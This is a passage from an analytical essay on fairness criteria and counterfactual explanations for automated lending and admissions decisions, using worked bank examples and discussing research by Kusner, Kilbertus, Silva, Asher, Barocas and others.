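Cooper and Bousdira therefore return to sufficient reasons, but change the definition in two ways. First, a reason needs to guarantee the outcome only among people who can exist. Second, a reason doesn't count if another reason covers everyone it covers and other people as well. The woman's leave guarantees that she gets no bonus, since only women can take it. But her sex also guarantees that she gets no bonus, and this reason also covers women who took no leave. Her sex is therefore the only reason that counts, and the decision is unfair.

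Ignoring a constraint can make an unfair decision look fair. Cooper and Bousdira imagine an adoption agency that may prefer parents of the child's race but must not hold it against a couple that they are of different races. Its formula approves a couple if both parents share the child's race, or if neither does but the parents share a race with each other. If any two of the three matches hold, the remaining one must hold as well, which leaves five possible cases:

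| First parent matches child | Second parent matches child | Parents match each other | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approved |
| yes | no | no | refused |
| no | yes | no | refused |
| no | no | yes | approved |
| no | no | no | refused |

Suppose both parents share the child's race. Without the constraint, the formula gives one sufficient reason for the approval, that both parents match the child, and the agency is allowed to use that reason. In the table, however, the agency approves a couple exactly when the parents match each other. This second reason covers both approved cases, so it is the only one that counts, and the agency is not allowed to use it.

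Counterfactuals can also hide the agency's rule. For example, the agency may refuse a couple in which only the first parent shares the child's race. A program that ignores the constraint can change only whether the second parent matches the child. It will then report that the couple would have been approved if the second parent had been of the child's race. This is true, but it leaves out that the change would also have made the parents the same race as each other, which is the only thing the agency's decisions depend on.

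A decision can also appear to depend on a protected feature when it does not. Suppose a free training course is open to anyone who is neither employed nor on maternity leave. Only employed people can be on maternity leave, so being out of work is enough to be accepted, even though the rule also mentions maternity leave, a protected feature.

Cooper and Bousdira show that a simpler test, constrained unawareness, can miss an unfair rule. It applies the unawareness test only to people who can exist. Their example has three yes-or-no features, *a*, *b* and *c*. Only *a* is protected, and it is true exactly when *b* and *c* differ. The classifier returns *a*. Two people with the same *b* and *c* must also have the same *a*, so no witness can exist and any classifier would pass. Yet no decision has a protected-free reason. The values of *b* and *c* together guarantee the outcome, but each value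 of *a* covers two combinations of *b* and *c*, so *a* is always the broader reason.

They also give a more realistic case, in which a company lets employees work from home if they have recently taken parental leave, except for part-time employees who took leave both before and after the birth. Women who take leave must take both kinds, and men who work part-time cannot take both. The rule does not refer to sex, so it satisfies constrained unawareness. But the exception can apply only to women, so a part-time man who has returned from leave may work from home while a part-time woman may not. By Cooper and Bousdira's definition, the only reason she is refused is that she is a woman who works part-time. The company could still give her the true and protected-free counterfactual that she could have worked from home if she had a full-time job.

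This verdict depends largely on the preference for broader reasons, which is open to question. "A woman who works part-time" is broader than "a part-time employee who took both kinds of leave" only because it also covers part-time women who took no leave. The company refuses those women for the same reason it refuses men who took no leave. It seems more natural to object that the exception singles out a combination that only women can have.

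Oddly, the preference also makes a classifier that uses a protected feature existentially fair if an unprotected feature always has the same value. The two features cover exactly the same people, so neither is the broader reason and both count, which gives every decision a protected-free reason. The classifier isn't universally fair, but when the two features always match, the only universally fair classifiers are those that treat everyone alike. Universal fairness is more useful for the adoption agency. Approving a couple only if both parents share the child's race is existentially fair, although it excludes all mixed-race couples. Approving a couple if at least one parent shares the child's race is universally fair.

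These difficulties arise only when constraints link protected features to unprotected ones. Without such links, existential and universal fairness coincide for a whole classifier, and Cooper and Bousdira prove that constrained unawareness is then equivalent to both. The equivalence still holds if there are constraints among the protected features, such as the fact that only women can be pregnant, or among the unprotected ones, because one possible person's protected features can still be given to another, as the proof for unconstrained features requires.

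They also identify a weaker condition on the constraints, called looseness. It fails if someone's unprotected features together imply one of their protected features, but people with different unprotected features can share that protected feature. For example, it fails for the woman on parental leave, because her leave implies her sex but many women have taken no leave. If the constraints are loose, constrained unawareness guarantees that every decision has at least one reason that contains no protected features. Looseness does not depend on the classifier, so a firm needs to check it only once.

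Where the definitions differ, the ones based on reasons are much harder to test. A single call to a SAT solver can test constrained unawareness. To show that a decision has a protected-free reason, one has to find a reason that guarantees the outcome for every possible person it covers, and then find, for every rival reason, a possible person who shows that the rival is not broader. Each switch between "there is" and "for every" can move a problem up a level in the polynomial hierarchy, whose first level consists of NP and co-NP. Cooper and Bousdira place the test for one decision at the third level. For a whole classifier, universal fairness stays at the third level and existential fairness rises to the fourth. These are upper bounds, so the true difficulty may be lower, but Cooper and Bousdira concede that the definitions are hard to apply in practice.

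The bank's rule satisfies all three definitions even though it penalizes part-time work. Women and men can both work part-time at any income, so no constraint links sex to the other features. Any objection to the rule has to consider why more women than men work part-time.

### Letting the effects of sex follow

Counterfactual fairness, the criterion that Kusner and colleagues proposed, requires a causal model. The model consists of the observed features, some background variables that nobody observes, and an equation for each feature that gives its value from its causes. For the bank, a small model is enough:

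$$\text{sex}\rightarrow\text{hours}\leftarrow U\qquad\qquad \text{hours}\rightarrow\text{decision}\leftarrow\text{income}$$

*U* stands for everything apart from sex that inclines a person towards part-time work. Suppose it runs from 1 to 100, with one woman and one man at each value, and that a woman works part-time if her *U* is above 40 and a man if his is above 80. Then 60 women and 20 men work part-time, as in the example.

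Now take a woman whom the bank refused because she works part-time. Finding out what would have happened if she had been a man takes three steps, known as abduction, action and prediction:

1. Abduction uses what is known about her to estimate the background variables. She works part-time, so her *U* is between 41 and 100, and each of these 60 values is equally likely.
2. Action sets her sex to male and leaves *U* as it is.
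3. Prediction works out the consequences. As a man she would work part-time only if her *U* were above 80, which is true of 20 of the 60 values. So there is a two-thirds chance that she would have worked full-time and got the loan.

A predictor *Ŷ* is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features *x* and protected attribute *a*, every outcome *y* and every alternative attribute *a′*,

$$P(\hat Y_{a}=y\mid x,a)=P(\hat Y_{a'}=y\mid x,a)$$

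The subscript on *Ŷ* is the attribute that the causal model gives the person. The model also changes any other features that the attribute affects. For the refused woman, the left side is the distribution of her outcome with her actual attribute, and the right side is the distribution if her attribute had been different. Her chance of approval is zero on the left and two thirds on the right, so the bank violates the criterion.

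The bank's explanation is still correct. She would have got the loan if she had worked full-time. That counterfactual is minimal, and it is protected-free because it changes her hours but not her sex. The test for a biased decision changes her sex while holding her hours fixed, and finds no bias. Counterfactual fairness also changes her sex but allows her hours to change as a result, which neither the explanation nor the test for bias takes into account.

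The figure of two thirds depends on the equations, and other equations fit the same data. If one set of background factors determined the hours a person would work as a woman and an unrelated set determined the hours they would work as a man, her chance of working full-time as a man would be 80%, the same as any man's. If everyone who would work part-time as a man would work full-time as a woman, her chance would be 100%. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, even experiments on every variable could not settle such questions, and they ask readers to treat the models as provisional.

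De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2024), in *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, try to do without a causal model. They object to changing only the sex on a record because this can turn a typical man of 190 cm and 85 kg into an improbable woman. Instead they match the population of women to the population of men in a way that changes their features as little as possible. At the bank, this would match 20 of the part-time women with the 20 part-time men and the other 40, again two thirds, with full-time men. De Lara and colleagues prove that their method agrees with certain causal models, including the common linear ones. But choosing the match with the least change is a convention, and the women's hours might have changed differently if they had been men.

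The simplest way to satisfy counterfactual fairness is to use only features that the protected attribute does not affect. The bank could ignore working hours, and all 200 applicants would then get a loan. But for the law school data, Kusner and colleagues assumed that race and sex affected both grades and exam scores, which left no observed feature to use. They instead estimated each student's underlying knowledge and predicted first-year grades from that. The typical error was 0.929, compared with 0.894 for a model that only left out race and sex. An explanation of that simpler model could never mention race, but in their simulations its predictions changed when they changed a student's race and updated the features that race affects. The simulations relied on their causal model, so they show what the criterion detects if that model is correct but cannot confirm that it is.

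A decision can also be counterfactually fair and have an explanation that names a protected feature. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, an insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. People of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. In the simplest version, the preference for red is

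$$X=A+U$$

where *A* is 1 for members of that race and 0 for others, and *U* is aggressiveness, which alone determines accidents. An insurer that uses only the car's colour overcharges members of that race. One that also uses race can compute *X* − *A*, which is exactly *U*, and the prediction is counterfactually fair.

Suppose this insurer charges more when the prediction is at least 2, so a driver with *A* = 0 and *X* = 2 pays the higher price. If the insurer changed only the race on the driver's record, the prediction would fall to 1, so "had you been of the other race, you would have paid less" is a minimal counterfactual. The decision is therefore biased under the definition used for the bank. But if the driver really had been of the other race, *X* would have been 3 and the price would have been the same. Race appears in the explanation because the formula uses it to correct for the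 effect of race on the choice of car.

### Effects that people accept as legitimate

One way to repair protected-free explanations may be to use a causal graph. Cooper and Bousdira describe a logical version of counterfactual fairness that treats a feature as protected if it is downstream of a protected one. Working hours would then be protected at the bank, and "had you worked full-time" would no longer count as a protected-free explanation. However, sex and race affect many things, some of which may be acceptable grounds for a decision.

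The standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, report that Berkeley accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Within departments, women did about as well as men or slightly better. The overall gap arose because more women applied to the departments that were hardest to get into.

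*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) defines a resolving variable as one that the protected attribute influences in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. In its admissions example, department choice is a resolving variable if one accepts that sex may influence admissions through it. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if a causal path from the protected attribute reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. At the bank, the only path from sex to the decision runs through working hours, so the decision shows unresolved discrimination unless working hours are a resolving variable.

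Kusner and colleagues allow for the same judgement in a second version of their criterion, which keeps the accepted features at their actual values when the protected attribute changes. If the bank's critics accept working hours, the refused woman keeps her part-time job when her sex changes, and the bank refuses her either way. The criterion then gives the same result as the test for a biased decision. So the bank's explanation leaves out something unfair only if the influence of sex on working hours, or the bank's use of it, is wrong.

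Data cannot be used to determine which variables are resolving, and even after someone has decided, the data may not be enough to apply that decision. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no criterion based only on the statistical pattern of attributes, features, outcomes and predictions can always detect unresolved discrimination. Their proof uses two causal graphs that can generate exactly the same data, although the best predictor shows unresolved discrimination in only one of them.

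On what Kilbertus and colleagues call the sceptical viewpoint, every path is suspect unless a resolving variable blocks it. On the benevolent viewpoint, every path is acceptable unless it runs through a feature that someone has labelled a proxy, such as a person's name. A predictor shows no proxy discrimination if changing the proxy's value, and letting the effects follow, would not change the distribution of predictions.

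Leaving the proxy out is enough to achieve this if the proxy affects no other feature. But suppose that employers respond to names, so that an applicant's name affects their work history *X* with strength β. A linear predictor that gives weight λ<sub>P</sub> to the name and λ<sub>X</sub> to work history is free of proxy discrimination only if

$$\lambda_P+\beta\lambda_X=0$$

If the predictor uses work history, it must also use the name to cancel the name's effect on work history. As with the red cars, an explanation may then mention the name even though the predictor removes the name's influence.

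Grabowicz and colleagues object that approving a whole path does not limit how much influence may pass along it. Accepting working hours as a ground for lending, for example, does not settle whether the penalty for part-time work should be 10 points or 30. A bank could use an approved feature to discriminate, as banks once used neighbourhoods to avoid lending to certain racial groups. For the bank whose loan officers penalised women, the right penalty for part-time work is zero, even if some penalty would be legitimate elsewhere.

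### Whether equal approval rates would do

Causal models are hard to build, but Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that comparing approval rates between groups can largely replace them.

They first prove that every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity if the background variables are independent of the protected attribute. Under counterfactual fairness, women have the same approval rate they would have had as men. If women's background variables are distributed like men's, that rate equals the men's actual rate, so women and men are approved at the same rate.

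Unequal approval rates rule out counterfactual fairness if *U* has the same distribution for women and men. The bank approved 40% of the women and 80% of the men. *U* has the same distribution for both in all three sets of equations that fit the bank's data, so its decisions are not counterfactually fair, whichever set is correct. Comparing approval rates is no longer a valid test if the women who apply for loans differ from the men who apply in ways that sex did not cause.

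Rosenblatt and Witter also argue for the converse, that a trivial modification can make any predictor that satisfies demographic parity counterfactually fair. They define the background variable as the predictor's own output. The modified predictor returns this variable unchanged, so altering the protected attribute does not affect the prediction.

Ricardo Silva, who helped invent counterfactual fairness, rejects this argument in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). He accepts that the basic form of counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity, though the versions that exempt certain paths do not. But he objects that labeling a number a background variable in a proof does not make it a cause.

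His counterexample uses a score that follows a normal distribution in each of two groups. The predictor measures how many standard deviations each person is above or below their own group's average. Its distribution is the same in both groups, so it satisfies parity. Whether it is counterfactually fair depends on ρ, the correlation between the scores the same person would get as a member of each group. If ρ is 1, everyone would have the same standing in the other group. If ρ is lower, people *z* standard deviations above their group's average would, on average, be only ρ*z* standard deviations above the other group's average. Nobody can measure ρ, because nobody has a score as a member of both groups.

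A simpler counterexample uses the bank. Suppose that women work part-time if their *U* is above 50, and men if theirs is 50 or below. The bank approves half of the women and half of the men, but every applicant it refused would have got the loan if they had been of the other sex.

Silva is right that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness, and Rosenblatt and Witter come close to conceding this. They note that other researchers had already shown it for cases where the causal model is given in advance, and they say that their own result applies when one may choose the model. An auditor who wants to know what would have happened to real applicants cannot choose the model. Equal approval rates therefore do not show that a bank's decisions are counterfactually fair, although unequal rates can be evidence that they are not.

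### Whether sex and race can be changed at all

To apply any of these causal criteria, we have to ask what would have happened to a person if their sex or race had been different. Some critics doubt that this question makes sense.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann criticize an assumption called modularity, that each arrow in a causal graph stands for a separate mechanism that could change while the others stayed the same. In the bank's graph, this would mean that women and men could become equally likely to work part-time without any change in what it is to be a woman or a man. They think this is a mistake about what sex is, because many of its supposed effects are part of what makes it the social category it is.

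They explain the idea with religion. Attending Sunday Mass and believing in the resurrection are part of what Catholicism consists of, not causes or effects of it. A modular graph would imply that all Catholics could replace Mass with a Saturday service at a Jewish temple without changing the religion. Likewise, they argue that part of what it means to be male or female in our society is that people regard mathematics as a male subject and that more men than women apply to study it.

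They also argue that sex discrimination would not be a special kind of wrong if sex were only a physical trait. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is irrational and unkind, but the wrong is not a special one, because earlobes have no social meaning. If society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, the trait would gain a social meaning, and there would be a reason to protect it.

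If they are right, the idea of a protected-free explanation is also doubtful. Suppose that part of what it means to be a woman is being expected to look after children and work fewer hours to do so. Then "you work part-time" is partly a statement about sex, and one cannot sort features neatly into protected and unprotected ones. Resolving variables depend on the same kind of sorting. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not claim that every decision based on such a feature is wrong. Judging that also requires a moral theory, so the bank could still argue that its penalty is justified.

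Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, raise a related problem about race and apply it to both explanations and fairness criteria. Their example is "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied the loan". They consider three views of what race is. If races do not exist, there is nothing to change. If race is a product of history and power that is worth talking about only to fight injustice, one cannot vary it separately from that setting. If race is a set of biological traits, the change would be possible, but they reject this view as scientifically outdated.

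They add that a counterfactual about race is vague even if it makes sense, because its truth can depend on which imaginary version of Nora one considers most similar to the real one. They want designers to state which view of race they adopt, whom they consulted about it, what they hold fixed when they change race, and what they lose by turning race into a variable.

Kusner and colleagues anticipated some of this. They treat a change of race as shorthand for many more specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make all of them together. For example, researchers can randomise the names on job applications, which changes the race that an employer perceives. Kasirzadeh and Smart answer that people also disagree about what the perception of race is, so the theory of race has to come first. Silva objects to the whole line of argument. He says that race may have many aspects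 that no single intervention could control, but this does not show that no aspect of race can be a cause.

Silva's point seems right but limited. The experiments with names support it by showing that employers respond to perceived race. But counterfactual fairness requires knowing what hours an applicant would have worked, or what school she would have attended, if she had been of another race from birth, and the experiments do not show this.

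The objection is weaker against the simpler tests. Changing "female" to "male" in a bank's record is a well-defined operation whatever sex is, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one can change what a decision-maker is told about an individual and observe the result. If the outcome changes, the classifier's decision depends on that entry. The problem arises when someone treats the edited record as a description of what the same woman would be like if she were a man.

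In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) propose using backtracking counterfactuals, which can leave a person's protected attribute unchanged. They start from a different outcome and ask what earlier circumstances would explain it for that person, keeping all the causal mechanisms in place and changing only the starting conditions. In the paper's example, an employer makes an offer to anyone who is either qualified or in the majority group. A minority applicant must be qualified to get the job, while a majority applicant need not be. One can therefore compare their opportunities without imagining either applicant in the other group.

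The same comparison works for the bank. In the first set of equations, a woman works full-time if her *U* is 40 or less. The women the bank refused have an average *U* of 70.5, so they would have needed a *U* 30.5 lower on average to get a loan. The refused men average 90.5 and needed 80, a difference of 10.5. The women's circumstances would have had to change almost three times as much as the men's, although the bank gives both the same protected-free explanation. Bynum and colleagues avoid the assumption of modularity, but they still need equations for how sex and other circumstances shape working hours, and several sets of equations fit the bank's data.

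## Arguments about which counterfactual a person should be given

A causal model can describe how sex affects an applicant's life, but it does not show which of several true counterfactuals a lender should give her. The lender or its software has to choose one, and that choice can determine whether the explanation mentions a protected feature.

### How the scale for income changes the explanation

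Suppose a bank scores applicants by their income in thousands of pounds, adds 5 points for men, and lends to anyone who scores at least 40. It refuses a woman who earns £35,000. She would have got the loan if she had earned £40,000, or if she had been a man on the same income. Each change is a minimal counterfactual, and the second shows that the decision is biased.

An explainer that reports the nearest counterfactual has to compare a £5,000 raise with a change of sex. Suppose it counts a change of sex as a distance of 1 and divides differences in income by £10,000. The raise is then at a distance of 0.5, so the explainer reports the raise and the explanation is protected-free. If it divides by £4,000 instead, the raise is at a distance of 1.25, and the explainer reports the change of sex. The classifier, the applicant and the decision are the same in both cases, but anyone who judges the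 decision by whether its explanation mentions sex will call it fair in the first case and unfair in the second.

Other women refused by the same bank would get these explanations:

| Woman's income | Is her refusal biased? | Nearest counterfactual, dividing by 10 | Nearest counterfactual, dividing by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £30,000 | no | earn £40,000 | be a man and earn £35,000 |
| £35,000 | yes | earn £40,000 | be a man |
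| £38,000 | yes | earn £40,000 | earn £40,000 |

With the larger divisor, no woman learns that her sex matters. With the smaller one, some women learn of the bank's bias, but they are not always the women whose own refusals are biased. The explanation given to the woman on £30,000 mentions sex, even though she would also have been refused as a man. The woman on £38,000 would have got the loan as a man, but her explanation does not mention sex.

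The scale used to measure a change in a feature often comes from the lender's data. The weighted distance that Wachter and colleagues suggest divides a change in income by the median absolute deviation of income, so a bank whose customers have more varied incomes would be more likely to give a counterfactual in which the applicant earns more. The formula gives no usable scale for sex. If more than half of the customers are women, the median absolute deviation of sex is zero and the program cannot divide by it, so someone has to choose how much a change of sex adds to the distance.

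The explanations for the law students were just as sensitive to the choice of distance, and explainers differ in more than the scales they use. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) compares the explanations that ten counterfactual algorithms produced for one refusal of credit. The explanations varied widely, and someone could get any feature into the explanation by switching algorithms.

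### Leaving out what nobody can change

Programs that recommend recourse usually freeze protected features, so the search may not change them. With sex frozen, the woman on £35,000 learns that she needed £40,000, whatever the divisor. She would get the same explanation from a bank that gave men no extra points and lent to everyone who earned £40,000. Because her explanation could not have mentioned sex, the omission is not evidence for or against bias. A search that finds no counterfactual might be a sign of bias, as it would be for an employed woman at a bank that lends to no women.

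There are good reasons to freeze these features. A woman who wants a loan next year cannot use the information that she would have been approved as a man. Wachter and colleagues noted that a single counterfactual may name something a person cannot change, even when she could have changed something else. Huang and Grote (2026) describe two philosophical defences of recourse in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano argue that people can plan their lives only if they understand how institutions will respond to what they do. Emily Sullivan and Philippe Verreault-Julien argue that recourse gives people real options, provided they can act on it and it is varied enough to suit different circumstances.

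But advice about recourse assumes that the decision was sound and that the applicant should change. *Explanation Hacking* (2024) argues that such advice has ethical costs and that explanations should aim at understanding instead. At the bank that favours men, a woman who follows the advice to earn another £5,000 is making up for 5 points that the bank would have given her if she were a man.

Huang and Grote therefore separate recourse from contestability, which they define as giving a person information that they can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. The information only has to show a serious possibility of error, so that someone reviews the decision. People usually contest a decision by pointing to features that should not have counted, such as race or age, and they tend to be unable to change these. Recourse needs features that they can change, so one counterfactual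 can't be expected to serve both purposes.

A person who wants to contest a decision shouldn't be limited to the nearest counterfactual either. Huang and Grote imagine that an employer rejects Kenji, who would have got the job with one more year of experience. He would also have got it if he were white, but the explainer counts that as a larger change. They argue that he may still rely on the counterfactual about race, because the measure of distance is open to dispute. The same argument applies to the woman on £35,000 when the bank divides by 10.

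A counterfactual that avoids protected features can still help to show discrimination if the applicant has other evidence. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose rejections led to a lawsuit over personality tests. The counterfactual in his case is that he would have got an interview if he had not scored badly on the tests. He also had to show that his illness lowered his scores and had little bearing on the work. Reports from earlier jobs helped with the second point, but another applicant with the same counterfactual might have no such reports.

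### When a fair explanation has to mention race

In *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, Asher, Paul and Russell (2020) call an explanation unfair to the person who asked for it if it hides a bias that affected her. This is nearly the opposite of how Amgoud and Cooper use "fair".

Asher and colleagues give the example of a bank that refuses a loan to a woman who earns €50,000 and tells her that she would have got it on €100,000. This is true, but she would also have got it on €50,000 if she had been a man. Asher and colleagues point out that counterfactuals are partial. They leave out background conditions, such as having no conviction for fraud, and do not describe how the classifier treats everyone else. They may also leave out other counterfactuals that are true of the same applicant. A bank can use this last omission to hide a bias whenever the applicant has at least two minimal counterfactuals,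 which Asher and colleagues call overdetermination.

Their remedy is to require a set of counterfactuals that together do three things:

- If the applicant did not know that a feature mattered, one of the counterfactuals changes that feature.
- If she was mistaken about a feature, for example about how much income she needed, one of them corrects the mistake.
- For every prejudicial factor that affects her, one of them gives her the desired outcome with that factor in her favour.

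They write the condition about prejudicial factors as

$$f(\Delta(x))=\pi \quad\text{and}\quad P(\Delta(x))=\Delta(x)$$

*x* is the applicant, Δ is a change to her features and π is the outcome she wanted. *P* is an operation that gives a person the favoured value of the factor, such as being white. The second equation means that the altered applicant already has that value, so applying *P* changes nothing. If the hidden bias in the example were about race, the bank would have to tell her that her actual salary would have been enough if she had been white.

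A prejudicial factor can be any combination of features that picks out a group exactly, even if it is not itself a recorded feature. The definition would therefore cover a list of women's account numbers, but not part-time work, because some men work part-time.

For the woman on £35,000, the explanation "earn £40,000" is fair by Amgoud and Cooper's definition but unfair by that of Asher and colleagues. Adding "or be a man" reverses both verdicts. A bank cannot satisfy Asher and colleagues' stricter definition by leaving out the evidence against itself. But under that definition, a fair explanation is no sign of a fair decision, since an explanation can be fair precisely because it exposes an unfair decision.

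The definition still has the problem of scale. Asher and colleagues require the counterfactuals to lie within some distance of the applicant, because more distant ones seem to describe a different person. If changing the applicant's sex exceeds that distance, no permitted explanation can reveal a bias against women.

Asher and colleagues also study how hard it is to get such an explanation from a reluctant bank, which they model as a game between the bank and the applicant. If the applicant can only ask for another counterfactual, the bank can keep offering irrelevant ones, and in the worst case she has to go through every possible change. With 20 yes-or-no features and no limit on distance, there are more than a million. If she can name the features to change, the search is easier but is still among the hardest problems in a class called PLS, and nobody knows a fast general method for solving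 those.

The search becomes easy if the applicant may challenge the bank. She claims that certain facts about her should have been enough, and the bank has to correct or complete the claim. If she says her salary should have been enough, the bank has to reply that it would have been enough if she were white. The number of moves grows only in proportion to the size of the full explanation.

These results concern finding everything that an adequate explanation must contain, but an applicant who already suspects sex discrimination needs to know only what would have happened if her record had said "male". Huang and Grote suggest letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model, which would let her test this one. Either arrangement depends on someone making sure that the bank answers truthfully.

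### What lenders assume when they choose features

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, examine counterfactuals alongside the short lists of reasons that American lenders must give refused applicants. Both name a few features and leave out the rest. Barocas and colleagues argue that how useful this selection is depends on four assumptions that lenders rarely justify.

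One assumption behind counterfactual explanations is that changing a feature corresponds to a clear action. An applicant who needs a higher income may find a better-paid job, but the model may then reject her because she has not worked there long enough. If she waits for a raise instead, her length of employment also increases, so she may need less extra income than the explanation stated.

Lenders also assume that the training data can put different features on a common scale. One lender's data might equate a year in the job with $5,000 of income, and a competitor's with $10,000. The two lenders could then give the same applicant different explanations, although neither scale reflects how hard it would be for her to get a raise or stay in the job another year.

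The third assumption is that an explanation can ignore the rest of a person's life. But someone who needs a new job for its health insurance should not stay in the old one to improve a credit score. Finally, lenders assume that the model will stay the same, that there are only two outcomes, and that moving a feature in the recommended direction always helps. The last of these would be false if a model favoured people who have spent two to four years in a job over those who have spent five or more.

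The assumption about scale matters most for judging fairness. Barocas and colleagues think the most sensible scale would reflect how much money, time or effort a change would take for the applicant. That would make the advice more useful, but changing sex or race would rank as so difficult that an explainer would almost never report it. The effect is much the same as freezing those features. They warn that counterfactuals chosen for ease of change "might conceal" that a decision depended largely on race, and might mislead applicants into thinking they controlled the outcome. They suggest that if the purpose is to reveal grounds for a complaint, the features to highlight may be the ones that nobody can change.

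Choosing helpful advice also requires information about an applicant's health, family and plans. Collecting it to respect her autonomy invades her privacy, which is part of her autonomy. If the lender doesn't collect it, the lender has to guess what would help her, and can guess in its own favor. For example, it might explain how to qualify for the interest rate that earns it the most money. Offering many counterfactuals, or letting applicants experiment with the model, would reduce the lender's power to choose advice that suits itself. But it could also reveal enough for someone to reconstruct the model, so firms are likely to resist.

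At a minimum, Barocas and colleagues want lenders to disclose how they generate explanations. They also suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like the duty lawyers owe their clients. If the bank disclosed that its program held sex fixed, the woman on £35,000 would know not to take the absence of sex from her explanation as a sign of fairness, but she still would not know that the bank gives men 5 extra points.

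### Giving two counterfactuals instead of one

*Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* (2023) proposes that a person who is refused should get two kinds of counterfactual. Positive evidence of fairness identifies a change under her control that would have led to a better decision. Negative evidence of fairness states that changing irrelevant attributes, such as race or sex, would not have helped. The proposal rests on the liberal egalitarian view that unequal treatment is justified only by features that were plausibly under people's control.

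The second counterfactual solves the problem of the divisor. Whether the bank divides income by 10 or by 4, it can't truthfully tell the woman on £35,000 that being a man would have made no difference, although it can truthfully tell her that a higher income would have got her the loan. The bank could even freeze sex when it searches for the first counterfactual, provided that it tests sex separately for the second.

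The separate test must cover combinations of attributes, because a bias may appear only when two of them change together, as in Bob's admission to the college. Huang and Grote describe a woman who would still be rejected if she were white or if she were a man, but not if she were a white man. Negative evidence that covers every combination of protected values is equivalent to saying that the decision is unbiased.

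The positive evidence adds nothing to this test and can be misleading. The article treats it as stronger when the change would have been easier for the person to make, so needing to pay off 2,000 dollars of debt is better evidence of a fair decision than needing to pay off 5,000. But at the bank that gives men 5 points, a woman earning £39,000 needed only £1,000 more and her refusal was biased, while a man earning £10,000 needed £25,000 more and his was not. The size of the change shows how close each of them came to getting the loan, not whether sex affected the outcome.

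The positive evidence can show that the person had some way to avoid the refusal. This evidence need not be advice, because a missed payment may have been avoidable at the time even though nobody can undo it now. The article argues that a lender has to justify blocking someone's access to credit, since people need credit for things like housing. If the refusal was fair, however, the lender does not owe the person advice on how to do better. Whether people can control a feature is a less convincing guide to whether it may count against them. People can change their religion, for example, but a lender should still ignore it. The article allows for an alternative standard, relevance to the task, which would handle this case better.

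Proxies are a harder problem for the proposal. The bank that penalises part-time work could give every woman it refuses both counterfactuals: that she would have got the loan if she had worked full-time, and that changing her sex on the record would have made no difference. The article describes Kusner and colleagues' criterion as if it also held all other features fixed, but the criterion lets her working hours change with her sex, so the bank fails it.

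The article's reply to critics who doubt that race can be changed creates a further difficulty. It accepts that the test changes the features that best predict race, not race itself. If the bank in the part-time example applied the same idea to sex, it would have to change working hours, the only other feature in its data that differs between women and men. The refused woman would then get the loan, which is evidence against the bank. But the bank also uses "had you worked full-time, you would have got the loan" as evidence that it treated her fairly. Choosing between these readings requires judging whether working hours are a fair ground for refusing a loan, and neither counterfactual can settle that.

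Under the proposal, lenders would also choose which attributes to test, although they would be asked to give reasons for their choice. Lenders can even deliberately mislead people by selecting which explanations to give them, and Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) conclude in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* that outside auditors would rarely be able to tell.

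## Tests of trained classifiers on public data

An auditor who can run a model does not have to rely on the counterfactuals a lender chooses to give. Researchers have tested trained models directly, usually on the same few public datasets. Models trained on the Adult dataset predict whether someone in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000, those trained on German predict whether a borrower was a good credit risk, and those trained on Compas predict whether a defendant would reoffend.

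### Searching for a pair that proves bias

Ignatiev and colleagues ran an early set of such tests in 2020. They trained boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, on these three datasets and on Ricci. The Ricci dataset covers 118 firefighters in a promotion dispute that reached the US Supreme Court. For each dataset they trained ten models, leaving out a different tenth of the records each time. They tested every model for each protected feature separately, which came to 110 tests.

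In each test, a solver searched for two records that differed only in the protected feature and got different outcomes. It found such a pair in 108 of the 110 tests. The other two tests were of Compas models that did not depend on the racial category "Other". Tests averaged less than a second for Compas and Ricci, 12 seconds for Adult and 87 seconds for German, although the slowest German test took almost 18 minutes.

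Almost every model violated unawareness, but the tests do not measure how many people this affected, because one pair is enough to fail a model and the pair need not resemble anyone in the data. Ignatiev and colleagues did not find the result surprising, since the models had received the protected features as inputs and nothing in the training discouraged their use.

The Adult and Compas datasets are themselves biased by the standard of unawareness, so a model that fits them perfectly must also violate unawareness. The German and Ricci datasets are not, so the models trained on them used protected features without needing to. This does not show that the German lenders were unbiased, because few of the 1,000 borrowers are likely to match on all their unprotected features.

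The solver did all of this without explanations. Explanations are more useful once a developer has removed the protected feature and an auditor wants to know which remaining features disadvantage a group.

### Which features hold each group back

In the first of two steps in *PreCoF*, Goethals, Martens and Calders (2023) train a model with the protected feature and use counterfactuals to find people whose unfavourable prediction would change if only that feature changed. They call this explicit bias, and it is the same as a biased decision.

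They then remove the protected feature, train the model again and look for implicit bias. For each person with an unfavourable prediction, their program changes one feature at a time, tries about ten typical values for it, and records whether any of them reverses the prediction. The measure for a feature *j* is

$$\mathrm{PreCoF}(j)=\mathrm{CoF}(j,\text{protected group})-\mathrm{CoF}(j,\text{others})$$

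where CoF(*j*, group) is the share of the group's unfavourable predictions that changing *j* alone would reverse.

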